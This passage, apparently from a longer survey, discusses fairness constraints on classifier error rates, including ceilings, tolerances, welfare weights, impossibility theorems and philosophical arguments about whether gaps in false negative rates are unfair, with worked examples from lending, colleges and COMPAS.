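A test on COMPAS data treated reoffending as the positive outcome, so the ceiling applied to each group's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to. Without a ceiling, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37 percent. A ceiling of 5 percent gave an overall error rate of 39 percent. Lowering the ceiling to zero raised the overall error rate to 44 percent, because the model could no longer predict that anyone would reoffend.

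Ceilings and tolerances can produce the same gap in opposite ways. The table below uses the college's applicants, with a weight of 1 on a false negative and 1.2 on a false positive.

| Rule | FNR in group A | FNR in group B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | 50% | 704 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 40% | 50% | 728 |
| Ceiling of 30% | 20% | 30% | 768 |
| Equal rates | 50% | 50% | 740 |

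The tolerance and the ceiling both leave a gap of 10 points. The college meets the tolerance by refusing more people in group A, without changing any decisions in group B. To meet the ceiling, it admits another 200 people from group B, 80 of whom finish, and group A's decisions stay the same. The ceiling results in a higher weighted error because it rules out narrowing the gap by refusing more people in group A, which would add less error.

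Unlike the equal-FNR constraint, a ceiling never lowers the implied weight on a false negative in any group, and it raises the weight only in groups that would otherwise exceed the ceiling. (If the groups must share one model, however, helping one of them can still change decisions in another.)

A ceiling on each group's false negative rate can still allow a large difference between groups, such as 5 and 30 percent under a ceiling of 30 percent, and that difference might be what people were complaining about. If the college predicts poorly for one group, it may also have to admit nearly everyone in that group to meet a low ceiling.

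Minimax on total error can leave a gap in false negative rates unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the college misclassifies about 34 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, so group A is worst off by this measure, even though group B's false negative rate is more than twice as high. Each group's error is already as low as the scores allow, so the minimax rule would change nothing. Diana and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for each group separately achieves minimax error. Their method is useful when groups overlap or when the model cannot legally use group membership as an input.

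### A cap on one error and a limit on the gap in the other

Fan and colleagues combine a cap with a tolerance. Their approach takes its name from Neyman and Pearson, the statisticians whose theory of hypothesis testing fixes the rate of one error and minimises the other. For a lender, with a positive being an applicant who would repay, the problem is to

minimise FNR, subject to FPR ≤ c and |FNR_A − FNR_B| ≤ τ.

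The cap c replaces the error weights. Fan and colleagues argue that a bank may find it hard to justify a cost for each kind of mistake, but can use policy or regulation to set an acceptable rate of lending to defaulters. They say several loan companies already use such caps. In a fully known population, every cap still corresponds to some ratio of weights, but the lender does not have to state that ratio.

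Their worked example shows that a limit on the gap in false negative rates can be met almost entirely by raising the lower rate. Defaulters in both groups have an average score of 0 and repayers an average of 4, but the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. With only a 10 percent cap on false positives, the threshold is 2.58 for everyone, and the false negative rate is about 8 percent in group A and 32 percent in group B. Also limiting the gap between these rates to 10 points moves the threshold to 3.20 for group A and 2.53 for group B. Group A's false negative rate rises to 21 percent, and group B's falls by less than one point, to 31 percent. The cap leaves little room to lend more in group B, where many defaulters have high scores, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from refusing more good borrowers in group A.

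Fan and colleagues also tested the method on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 6,636 of whom defaulted. An ordinary classifier approved 63 percent of defaulters and refused 6 percent of the customers who would have paid. With a 10 percent cap on the share of defaulters approved, and a 5-point limit on the gap in that share between men and women, their less conservative algorithm approved 9 percent of defaulters and refused 70 percent of good customers. Compared with the ordinary classifier, it refused about four more good customers for each additional default avoided, on average. Nearly all of these extra refusals came from the cap, which led to the refusal of 70 percent of good customers even without the limit on the gap. However, with the cap alone, the gap exceeded 5 points in 46 percent of 1,000 repeated runs, compared with 5.5 percent when the algorithm also controlled the gap.

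The method is designed to keep such violations rare, which neither a tolerance on the training data nor a pair of error weights can guarantee. But its solution does not depend on the overall share of applicants who default, as long as the scores and the mix of groups stay the same among defaulters and among repayers. If defaults doubled in a recession, the lender would approve the same share of defaulters and make about twice as many bad loans, whereas a lender that minimised expected cost would become stricter.

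### Welfare weights

Economists usually put concern for a group into the objective instead of adding a constraint. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, consider a planner who has a fixed number of places and chooses whom to admit in order to maximise the sum of

ψ × p

over the people admitted. Here p is a person's expected outcome, such as the probability of finishing a course, and ψ is a weight for that person's group. The planner admits people in order of ψ × p until the places run out, so a group with a larger weight has a lower threshold.

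A group's weight changes decisions when its members compete with others for limited places, or when the weight applies to only one kind of error. If the college could admit as many people as it liked, counting every error in group B 1.5 times would not change that group's threshold, which depends only on the ratio of α to β.

The main attraction is that the planner does not have to make the predictions less accurate. Rambachan and colleagues prove that a preference for equity should change the thresholds but not how the algorithm learns from data, and that the algorithm should use every informative variable, including group membership. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) had made the same argument about college admissions, with an example in which including race as a predictor increased both equity and efficiency. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, adds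 that limiting the gap between groups' errors can produce a rule that is worse for both groups than some alternative. Maximising a sum that gives both groups positive weights cannot produce such a rule, if the sum measures what matters to them.

Welfare weights do not guarantee any particular gap in false negative rates. Suppose the college has 1,000 places, as many as it filled before it adopted any constraint. With a weight of 1 on group A and anything from 1 to just under 1.5 on group B, it admits the same people as before, and the false negative rates are 20 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Just above 1.5, applicants from group B with a score of 0.4 move ahead of applicants from group A with a score of 0.6. The rates become 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and 60 fewer students finish. At exactly 1.5 these applicants tie, and the college could split the places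 to give both groups a rate of 35 percent, but the objective does not favour that split over any other. With continuous scores the rates would change gradually, but the planner would still have to calculate the gap that a given weight produces.

The weight can instead depend on how well a group is doing. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) describes someone who does not yet know which group they will belong to and dislikes that risk. This person would maximise the average of φ(U) across groups, where U is a group's expected utility and φ rises more and more slowly as U increases, so an extra unit of utility counts for more in a group that has less. In the limit, as the dislike of risk grows, only the worst-off group counts, which is the minimax view with utility in place of error rates.

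Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, builds a similar concern into the constraint. A positive is an applicant who would repay a loan. Refusing a poor applicant does more harm than refusing a rich one, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has few. Ramnarayan would therefore equalise the expected harm from false negatives rather than their frequency. If a wrongful refusal hurts poor applicants twice as much as rich ones, a false negative rate of 20 percent among the rich requires a rate of 10 percent among the poor. The amount of data needed grows quickly if the harm depends on many characteristics besides income.

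Both approaches need someone to measure harm or to state how much more one group's outcomes should count. Fan and colleagues doubt that this is practical, since social preferences are hard to measure and the available proxies can be misleading. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, though they accept that people may disagree in some settings, such as criminal sentencing.

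A planner's weights also do not directly affect a private lender with different aims. For markets where some firms discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues recommend making firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, while letting them use any variable that predicts the outcome. The regulator could then check whether a firm's decisions followed from its predictions. Their proof assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in every group, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination. Disclosure would not be enough for a regulator that also wanted to narrow the gap in false negative rates.

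## Does a gap in false negative rates show unfairness?

Most of these compromises assume that a gap in false negative rates counts against a classifier, even if other considerations matter more. Several philosophers and computer scientists reject that assumption. They argue that a decision-maker can treat every person correctly and still miss a much larger share of deserving people in one group than in another, and that such a gap needs no correction.

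### Clear cases and close calls

Base rates differ in both the loan and college examples, but a gap in false negative rates can appear even when base rates are equal. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives an example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Forty people each receive a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random into one of two rooms. A positive is a person whose coin will land heads, and the classifier predicts heads for every coin with a label above 0.5. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

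| Label | Prediction | Room A: people | Room A: heads | Room B: people | Room B: heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | heads | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | heads | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.4 | tails | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.125 | tails | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Each room has ten positives, who make up half the people in it. The classifier misses one positive in room A and four in room B, so the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent. It uses the same threshold in both rooms, and its scores are the best possible. The gap arises because the labels in room A are mostly far from 0.5, while those in room B are all close to it.

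This effect is called infra-marginality. A threshold determines how the classifier treats marginal people, whose scores are at the threshold. An error rate also depends on how many people score far from the threshold, where mistakes are rare. Hedden credits the idea to Ian Ayres, who discussed it in 2002, and notes that Corbett-Davies and Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms.

The classifier could close the gap by predicting heads for three-quarters of the 0.4 coins in room B. On average, it would correctly predict three more heads and make 4.5 more false predictions of heads, so total errors in the two rooms would rise from 12 to 13.5. This would not seem to make the predictions fairer to anyone in room B.

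### What unequal base rates rule out

When base rates do differ, arithmetic rules out some combinations of equal rates. Let the positive predictive value, or PPV, be the share of accepted people who are truly positive. In a group of n people, the classifier accepts nπ(1 − FNR) positives. For each of them it accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV negatives on average. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the n(1 − π) negatives in the group gives

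FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the loan table, 90 percent of accepted applicants repay in both groups. If better records let the lender accept three-quarters of group B's creditworthy members while keeping that repayment rate, the false negative rate would be 25 percent in both groups, but the false positive rate would be 21 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B. The other two factors are now equal, so the false positive rates must be proportional to π/(1 − π), which is 2.6 in group A and 1.2 in group B.

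Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that if two groups have equal PPVs and different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The identity allows an exception for a classifier that never classifies a negative as positive. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rates can be equal at any level.

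COMPAS shows the same pattern. With reoffending as the positive outcome, Chouldechova found that its PPVs were about equal for black and white defendants when "high risk" meant a score above 4, and at all higher cutoffs. The error rates differed at every cutoff. Critics who thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low had suggested 7, but the error rates still differed substantially there.

Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV. The coins' labels are perfectly calibrated, yet 75 percent of the heads predictions are correct in room A and only 60 percent in room B. PPV depends on how far above the threshold the accepted people's scores are, which can differ between groups even if each score means the same in both.

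Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores instead of decisions. They considered three conditions:

- (A) the score is calibrated within each group;
- (B) negatives have the same average score in both groups;
- (C) positives have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including one that uses lotteries.

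A short proof uses the relation between generalised error rates that Pleiss and colleagues relied on. For a calibrated score, the average of 1 − p among positives is (1 − π)/π times the average of p among negatives. Conditions B and C require each average to be the same in both groups. If π differs between the groups, both averages must therefore be zero, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

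Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets the three conditions, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but do not guarantee it. In the coin example, the average label among people whose coins land heads is 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B.

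Neither theorem rules out equal false negative rates. A college can still achieve them by using a separate threshold for each group instead of a single one, though it then usually gives up equal PPVs. Whether it should make this change is a moral question that the theorems do not settle.

### Results from 2026

Recent work extends the impossibility results to other combinations of criteria. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, compare equalized odds with demographic parity (equal acceptance rates). A group's acceptance rate is

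FPR + π × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their acceptance rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. The classifier then accepts negatives as readily as positives, so it does no better than a lottery. Their hypothetical bank has base rates of 33 and 10 percent and accepts 30 percent of the positives and 30 percent of the negatives in each group. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, recommend checking whether base rates are equal before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use.

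Smola and Smola (2026) prove more generally, in *The Pokémon Theorem*, that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a classifier is fair. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people the classifier accepts. They represent each such criterion as a direction in an infinite-dimensional space, and the difference between the groups' data as a vector in the same space. A classifier satisfies a criterion when this vector is at right angles to the criterion's direction. If the classifier satisfies every criterion on a finite list but the groups' data still differ, the vector's own direction represents another criterion, which the classifier violates. This holds even when base rates are equal. A version for error rates compares the groups' data separately among positives and among negatives.

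The paper's term for the remaining difference, "residual unfairness", is too strong. The coins in the two rooms have different labels, but nobody has treated either room unfairly. The theorem is a good reason not to accept equal false negative rates as proof of fairness, but it does not show that unequal rates are unfair.

Smola and Smola also put a number on the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. If a calibrated score satisfies the m best-chosen criteria for equal error rates, the average distance between a person's score and their outcome (0 or 1) is at most

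1/(√(m + 1) × |π_A − π_B|)

in each group. Meeting more of the criteria therefore eventually forces the score towards perfect prediction. But if base rates are 72 and 54 percent, as in the loan table, the bound does not exclude any calibrated score until m is over 100.

### The argument from coins

Hedden uses the coins to test which statistical criteria are necessary for fairness. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. The coin classifier uses only the label, which is the relevant fact about each coin. It does not use the room, which has no effect on the label, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Yet the classifier violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, including equal false negative rates and Hellman's equal ratio of error rates. Only calibration within groups holds for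 every way of dividing the people and coins between the rooms.

The argument also works without coins. Suppose a calibrated tool predicts reoffending, and someone assigns the defendants to two rooms at random. The false negative rates in the rooms might be very different by chance. Past injustice may have affected who reoffends, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

This is a narrow sense of unfairness, in which an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group. Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions. He accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and that using different thresholds for different groups may sometimes be the best remedy. He compares this to a city that introduces a congestion charge and cuts taxes for low earners, instead of designing the charge to fix inequality. Supporters of the equal-FNR constraint can therefore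 accept his argument about predictions and still defend the constraint as a rule for decisions. But they need a reason other than the gap, since adding rewards and penalties for the coin holders would not make the coin classifier unfair.

Hedden's positive case for calibration is that if the same score meant different probabilities in two groups, it would be different evidence about their members, which seems to treat them differently because of their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objected in 2025 that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. A score of 0.6 might mean a 60 percent chance of repayment for both men and women, but 70 percent for self-employed women. Hu's objection weakens the claim that a calibrated score means the same for everyone, but it does not support equal false negative rates,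 which also depend on which groups one compares.

### Complaints about a grading scheme

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks who could complain about unequal error rates. Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and says that similar arguments apply to false negatives, but does not work them out. Changing the labels is enough to adapt the main example to false negatives.

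A lecturer grades papers that each deserve either an A or a B. If deserving an A counts as positive, a paper that deserves an A but gets a B is a false negative. (Long calls it a false positive because he treats a B as the positive prediction.) Section 1 of the course has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. In both sections, 80 percent of the Bs are correct, but the false negative rate is 10 percent (2 of 20) in section 1 and 40 percent (4 of 10) in section 2.

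Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a deserving student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the lecturer would have graded the same paper in the same way. Long argues that if a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in another group, nobody has a complaint based on that rate, and the gap alone is not unfair.

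The numbers are not quite as Long describes them. The Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct, compared with 6 of the 10 in section 2, so the grades are not calibrated. This does not support Filbert's complaint, because calibration would make the gap in false negative rates larger. If both grades were correct 80 percent of the time in each section, the rates would be about 7 and 47 percent.

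The reply works because Filbert's paper would be the same in either section. It is less convincing for a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood, whose credit file might have looked better had they grown up elsewhere. That borrower does have a reason to wish they belonged to another group. Long could answer that the reason is their weak file, not the group's false negative rate, and that a borrower with an equally weak file in the other group is no better off. This seems right about the rate, but it leaves open whether a lender should do something about files that are weak because of disadvantage, as Grant argues.

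Long's second argument is that equalising error rates can have effects that nobody would want. Suppose a programme gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. If it used the COMPAS cutoff in Broward County, it would miss 28 percent of the black defendants who would be rearrested and 48 percent of the white ones. Equalising these false negative rates would mean giving more payments to white defendants or fewer to black defendants. Long reaches the same conclusion about false positive rates. The argument is a good one against the claim that fairness always favours closing a gap, but not against the claim that it sometimes does.

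The argument also helps explain the appeal of the phrase "equal opportunity". If a lender knew which applicants would repay but could not lend to all of them, a lottery with equal chances would be fair, and it would give every group the same expected false negative rate. Long suggests that people apply this intuition to cases where the lender does not know who would repay. In those cases, the lender has to weigh two possible mistakes about each applicant, and can equalise the rates only by using different thresholds for different groups.

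Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. If many of a neighbourhood's creditworthy residents cannot borrow, each further refusal may do more harm, for example by closing another local business, so the weight on a false negative, α, should be higher for that neighbourhood. This is a reason to narrow the gap, but someone who minimises weighted errors can act on it without adopting the equal-rates constraint.

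### Replies to the argument from coins

Viganò and colleagues object to comparing people with coins, because a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score of 0.6 describes how often people with similar files have repaid. Reliable borrowers in either group can complain that the lender is judging them by other people's records, so this complaint does not explain what is wrong with a gap between groups.

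A more important difference is that the rooms had no effect on the coins, while race and class affect both how people behave and what evidence exists about them. Hedden acknowledges this, but points out that a single counterexample, even an unrealistic one, shows that a criterion is not necessary. This is correct, but it does not rule out the view that a gap can be unfair when it results from injustice.

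Lazar and Stone take a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that background injustice can give us reasons to care about differences in a model's performance, and that these reasons need not apply in every possible world. A case about coins therefore cannot refute their view. But their standard concerns a model's accuracy, not its false negative rate. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, a college with a threshold of 0.5 is not failing group B by this standard, because group B has the lower overall error rate despite its higher false negative rate.

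Babic and Johnson King proposed in 2025 that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. In the coin example, the classifier weighs errors identically in both rooms, yet it makes three false positives for each false negative in room A and one for each in room B. The example shows that this evidence is weak unless one knows how the scores are spread, but it does not refute their view, because initial evidence can be misleading.

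Benjamin Eva would replace the usual criteria with "base-rate tracking", which requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences between their base rates. The coins pass, since the average label and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Any score that is calibrated within groups also passes, so the criterion does not count a gap in false negative rates as unfair. But meeting the criterion is not sufficient for fairness, because a lender could do so by giving every member of a group that group's base rate as a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be fair to ignore real differences in risk, as when an airport screens everyone's bags.

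Base-rate tracking also cannot be combined with both groups having the same average score among positives and the same average score among negatives. If these averages are s₁ and s₀, the groups' overall average scores differ by (π_A − π_B) × (s₁ − s₀). When base rates differ, this equals π_A − π_B only if s₁ − s₀ is 1, which means perfect prediction. Smola and Smola cover this case in their proof.

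Beigang proposes comparing only people who are alike in every respect except the group trait, and requiring equalized odds and equal predictive value among them. Matching the loan applicants by score shows what this might involve. Each group can supply a sample of 300 people with a score of 0.9, 250 with 0.6 and 150 with 0.2. In each sample, 450 people would repay. At the single threshold of 0.8, 180 of those 450 are refused, so both false negative rates are 40 percent and the original gap disappears.

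If the lender instead equalises the rates in the full population by lending to 225 of the 325 people in group B with a score of 0.6, the matched false negative rates become 40 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. Comparing applicants with equal scores therefore supports the single threshold over the equal-FNR constraint.

The result depends on which characteristics we match applicants on. A critic could argue that having a lower income is partly what it means to belong to a disadvantaged racial group in a particular society, so comparing only applicants with equal incomes removes some of the disadvantage the comparison was supposed to detect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related point about sex and studying mathematics. Matching therefore cannot settle the dispute until people agree which differences between applicants justify treating them differently.

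### An ordinary hiring committee

The coins were meant to show that only calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration isn't necessary either, by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past sexism, 180 of the men and only 20 of the women are qualified. Among both men and women, a committee correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified ones.

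| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified, but judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified, and judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |

The false negative and false positive rates are 10 percent for both sexes. But 84 percent of the men whom the committee judges qualified really are, compared with 27 percent of the women, so its judgements are not calibrated. Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would show no bias here, and few people would say the committee had treated the men unfairly.

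Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we cannot hold all three views: that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in criminal sentencing, and that the two do not differ in this respect. He would give up the view that it is unfair in sentencing. He considers whether the cases differ because a computer is involved, because one decision harms people and the other benefits them, or because the state makes one of them, but finds none of these explanations convincing. For example, if a hiring committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange to call only the computer unfair.

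He also uses Long's argument to criticise calibration. An unqualified man might complain that the women the committee judges qualified are more often unqualified than the men it judges qualified. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of passing would still have been 10 percent, so the difference gives him no reason to wish he had been a woman.

To restore calibration, the committee would have to use sex as evidence. An employer who did this and gave both kinds of error equal weight would hire the men judged qualified and none of the women, since even a woman judged qualified has only a 27 percent chance of being qualified. The false negative rate would be 10 percent for men and 100 percent for women, and total errors would fall from 100 to 70.

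Hedden discusses a similar conflict between calibration and ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance, a calibrated prediction would have to use the room. He says he would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. The hiring case makes that choice much less attractive, but it does not show that equal error rates are always necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

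### Two explanations for the same numbers

The employer who hires only men appears to be profiling applicants by sex, but could produce the same numbers by ignoring sex and relying only on experience. Suppose experience has four levels. The highest level consists of 194 men, of whom 84 percent are qualified. The next has 66 women, of whom 27 percent are qualified. The third has 306 men, of whom 6 percent are qualified, and the lowest has 434 women, of whom less than 1 percent are qualified. The employer hires everyone at the highest level.

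In both cases, the employer makes the same decisions about the same numbers of qualified and unqualified men and women. In the first, a woman loses the job because of her sex, while a man with the same verdict from the committee gets it. In the second, she loses it because she has less experience. The lack of experienced women may still be unjust, but the employer has not held any woman to a higher standard than a man.

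This can happen with continuous scores too, as it does with two imaginary lenders that Hardt and colleagues constructed. The two groups are the same size and have base rates of 88 and 12 percent. The first lender's measure of behaviour is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its best score adds 1 to this measure for members of the first group and subtracts 1 for members of the second. The second lender's only variable, wealth, has the same distribution as that score.

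If the two errors have equal weight, the best rule accepts people with a score above zero. For both lenders, its false negative rate is 2 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second. The best way to equalise both error rates makes each 16 percent and raises the overall error rate from 8 to 16 percent.

The best score is calibrated for both lenders, so a calibration test cannot distinguish them either. Seeing the individual variables would not help an analyst who did not know what they meant, because wealth could equal the behavioural measure plus the group adjustment for every person. The analyst would need to know which variable affects repayment and which is only a proxy for group membership.

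### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is empirical. An auditor can calculate the gap that a single threshold on calibrated scores would produce. In the loan table, this accounts for the entire gap of 25 percentage points. If the lender's actual gap were 35 points, the other 10 would have another cause, such as miscalibrated scores or stricter treatment of group B. Both sides would want the lender to correct it.

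The auditor could then test whether the lender can predict repayment more accurately. If rent records for a sample of group B's applicants would identify many more of the people who repay, the gap exists partly because the lender has not collected such evidence.

The auditor must also learn why each variable predicts repayment, which experiments or knowledge of how borrowers come to default can sometimes reveal.

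A gap in false negative rates may remain even when the scores are calibrated, the lender uses a single threshold, no better evidence is available at a reasonable price, and no variable merely stands in for the group. The coin example is a good reason to think such a gap is not unfair in itself. Someone who still objects to it must believe either that people are entitled to a loan because they would repay it, whatever the lender could have known, or that a lender should not pass on disadvantages that others caused. More data would not settle whether either view is right.

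Two reliable borrowers may have equally thin credit files and the same score. One has a thin file because banks refused to serve their neighbourhood, and the other because they prefer cash. Someone who thinks the lender owes more to the first borrower has a reason to give more weight to wrongly refusing that person. But this reason depends on the borrower's history and would apply whatever the gap between the groups' false negative rates, so it does not require those rates to be equal.

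## What equal rates cost, and who pays

Someone who believes that a gap in false negative rates is unfair might still accept it if closing it did enough harm. Researchers have measured that harm in lost profit, violent crime and wrong decisions. Some found substantial harm, and others found hardly any.

### Lost profit and extra crime

Hardt and colleagues worked out what several rules would cost a lender, using the American credit scores from 2003. For Asian, white, Hispanic and black people, they knew how many people in each group had each score and how often those people defaulted. They imagined a lender that makes money on applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82 percent, and compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn.

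| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

A lender that uses a single threshold for all races earns slightly less than the maximum profit because people of different races with the same score defaulted at different rates. Requiring equal false negative rates costs the lender 7.2 percent of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what equal acceptance rates cost. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal false negative rates.

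These losses depend heavily on what counts as a default. About 18 percent of people at the usual cutoff score fell behind on some account, but only about 2 percent of new loans to such people went bad. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it made the differences between the rules easier to see. The 7.2 percent figure is therefore useful for comparing the rules but a poor guide to what a real lender would have lost in 2003, let alone today.

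The best-known estimate in criminal justice comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used ProPublica's Broward County data in 2017. They kept 3,377 black and white defendants whose records showed whether police had arrested them for a violent crime within two years, and built a risk model from everything in the data except race. In pairs of one violent reoffender and one other defendant, the model ranked the reoffender as higher risk 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. For each rule, they assumed that 30 percent of defendants were detained and estimated how much violent crime the rest would commit. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model to 70 percent of the defendants and testing it on the others.

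With a single threshold, the court would detain 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants who would not commit a violent crime. These are false negative rates if "positive" means that a defendant would not commit a violent crime.

Equalising the error rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent. About 14 percent of the people in jail would be defendants who would have been released under the single threshold. Across all 3,377 defendants, that means jailing roughly 140 lower-risk white defendants and releasing the same number of higher-risk black defendants. Equalising detention rates for the two races would raise violent crime by 9 percent.

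### Studies that found small costs

The two-player training game had more encouraging results in tests on four datasets. The game and most of the rival methods removed much or all of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, whether the goal was equalized odds or equal acceptance rates. The clearest exception was a Dutch census dataset, where the error rate rose proportionally more than in the others. The task there was to predict who had a prestigious occupation, and the groups were men and women.

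In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani concluded that equalising recall, which also equalises false negative rates, reduced accuracy only negligibly in the public programmes they studied. They also pointed out that fairness depends on how officials act on a model's predictions, so equal rates in the model's output do not guarantee equal rates in the final decisions.

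In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt made a much larger comparison, of more than 11,000 trained models on 11 prediction tasks from six datasets. In every case, they could reach the best available combination of accuracy and equal error rates by taking the most accurate model and adjusting its decisions afterwards. Engineers can use this method to limit the loss of accuracy, but the result doesn't show how large that loss will be. It also suggests that earlier after-the-fact adjustments may have failed because they started with a weaker model.

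### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Suppose that under the single threshold, 250 of the released defendants in Broward County would commit a violent crime. A 7 percent increase would be about 18 more. Because the number of people in jail is fixed, each of those 18 releases also means jailing someone who would not have committed a violent crime. The resulting 36 additional wrong decisions among 3,377 defendants would lower accuracy by about one percentage point. A computer scientist could report this result as a negligible loss and a county sheriff as a serious one.

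The method used to enforce the constraint can also add errors that the constraint does not require. Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach for each permitted gap in true positive rates, using only each person's group and probability of being positive. They compared this minimum with the results of existing methods on synthetic data, labelled images and census records. Several methods had higher error rates than the minimum even when the permitted gap was so wide that the constraint should have had no effect. Someone who compared such a method with an ordinary classifier would wrongly attribute errors caused by poor training to the fairness constraint.

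Even the smallest possible loss from equalising the rates varies between datasets, and better scores usually reduce it. Hardt and colleagues expected the lender's 7.2 percent loss to shrink if credit scores improved. In Broward County, violent crime is hard to predict, and even the improved model ranked a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

The loss from equalising the rates also depends on how much the score distributions differ between the two groups. When base rates are far apart, the thresholds usually have to move further, and each further step adds a larger loss than the last. If a repaid loan earns one unit and the lender breaks even at an 82 percent chance of repayment, lending to someone with an 80 percent chance loses 0.11 units on average. Lending to someone with a 70 percent chance loses 0.67, or six times as much. Studies of the same constraint may therefore find a tiny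 loss when the groups have similar scores and a large one when the scores are very different.

A lender can usually make more loans if it accepts more defaults, but a jail or a college may have a fixed number of places. One group's false negative rate can then fall only if someone else loses a place. If the college in the earlier example had exactly 1,000 places, equal false negative rates would move 150 of them from group A to group B. Of the 150 students who lost places, 90 would have finished, compared with 60 of the 150 who gained them.

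Under a fixed budget, treating groups more equally sometimes only slightly reduces the number of people helped. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated the free rides to court described in their poll, with 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents and $10,000 to spend. The most effective policy got 730 more people to court and gave about 30 percent of the rides to black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced that number to 710, a loss of less than 3 percent. The simulation equalised shares of rides, not false negative rates, but it shows that a large shift between groups can have little effect on the total when many people on either side of the cutoff would benefit about equally.

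### Who bears the cost

The total loss does not show who bears it. In the credit example, the lender pays for additional defaults, and some creditworthy people in the groups with higher approval rates lose access to loans. In Broward County, the losses fall on the lower-risk white defendants who go to jail and the victims of the additional crimes. If much violent crime stays within a community, as defenders of the single threshold argue, many of those victims would be black.

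It is easier to see who gains and who loses in medicine, where both kinds of error fall on the patient. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied diabetes using data from 18,000 participants in an American health survey from 2011 to 2018. Their model estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. A positive is again a person with diabetes.

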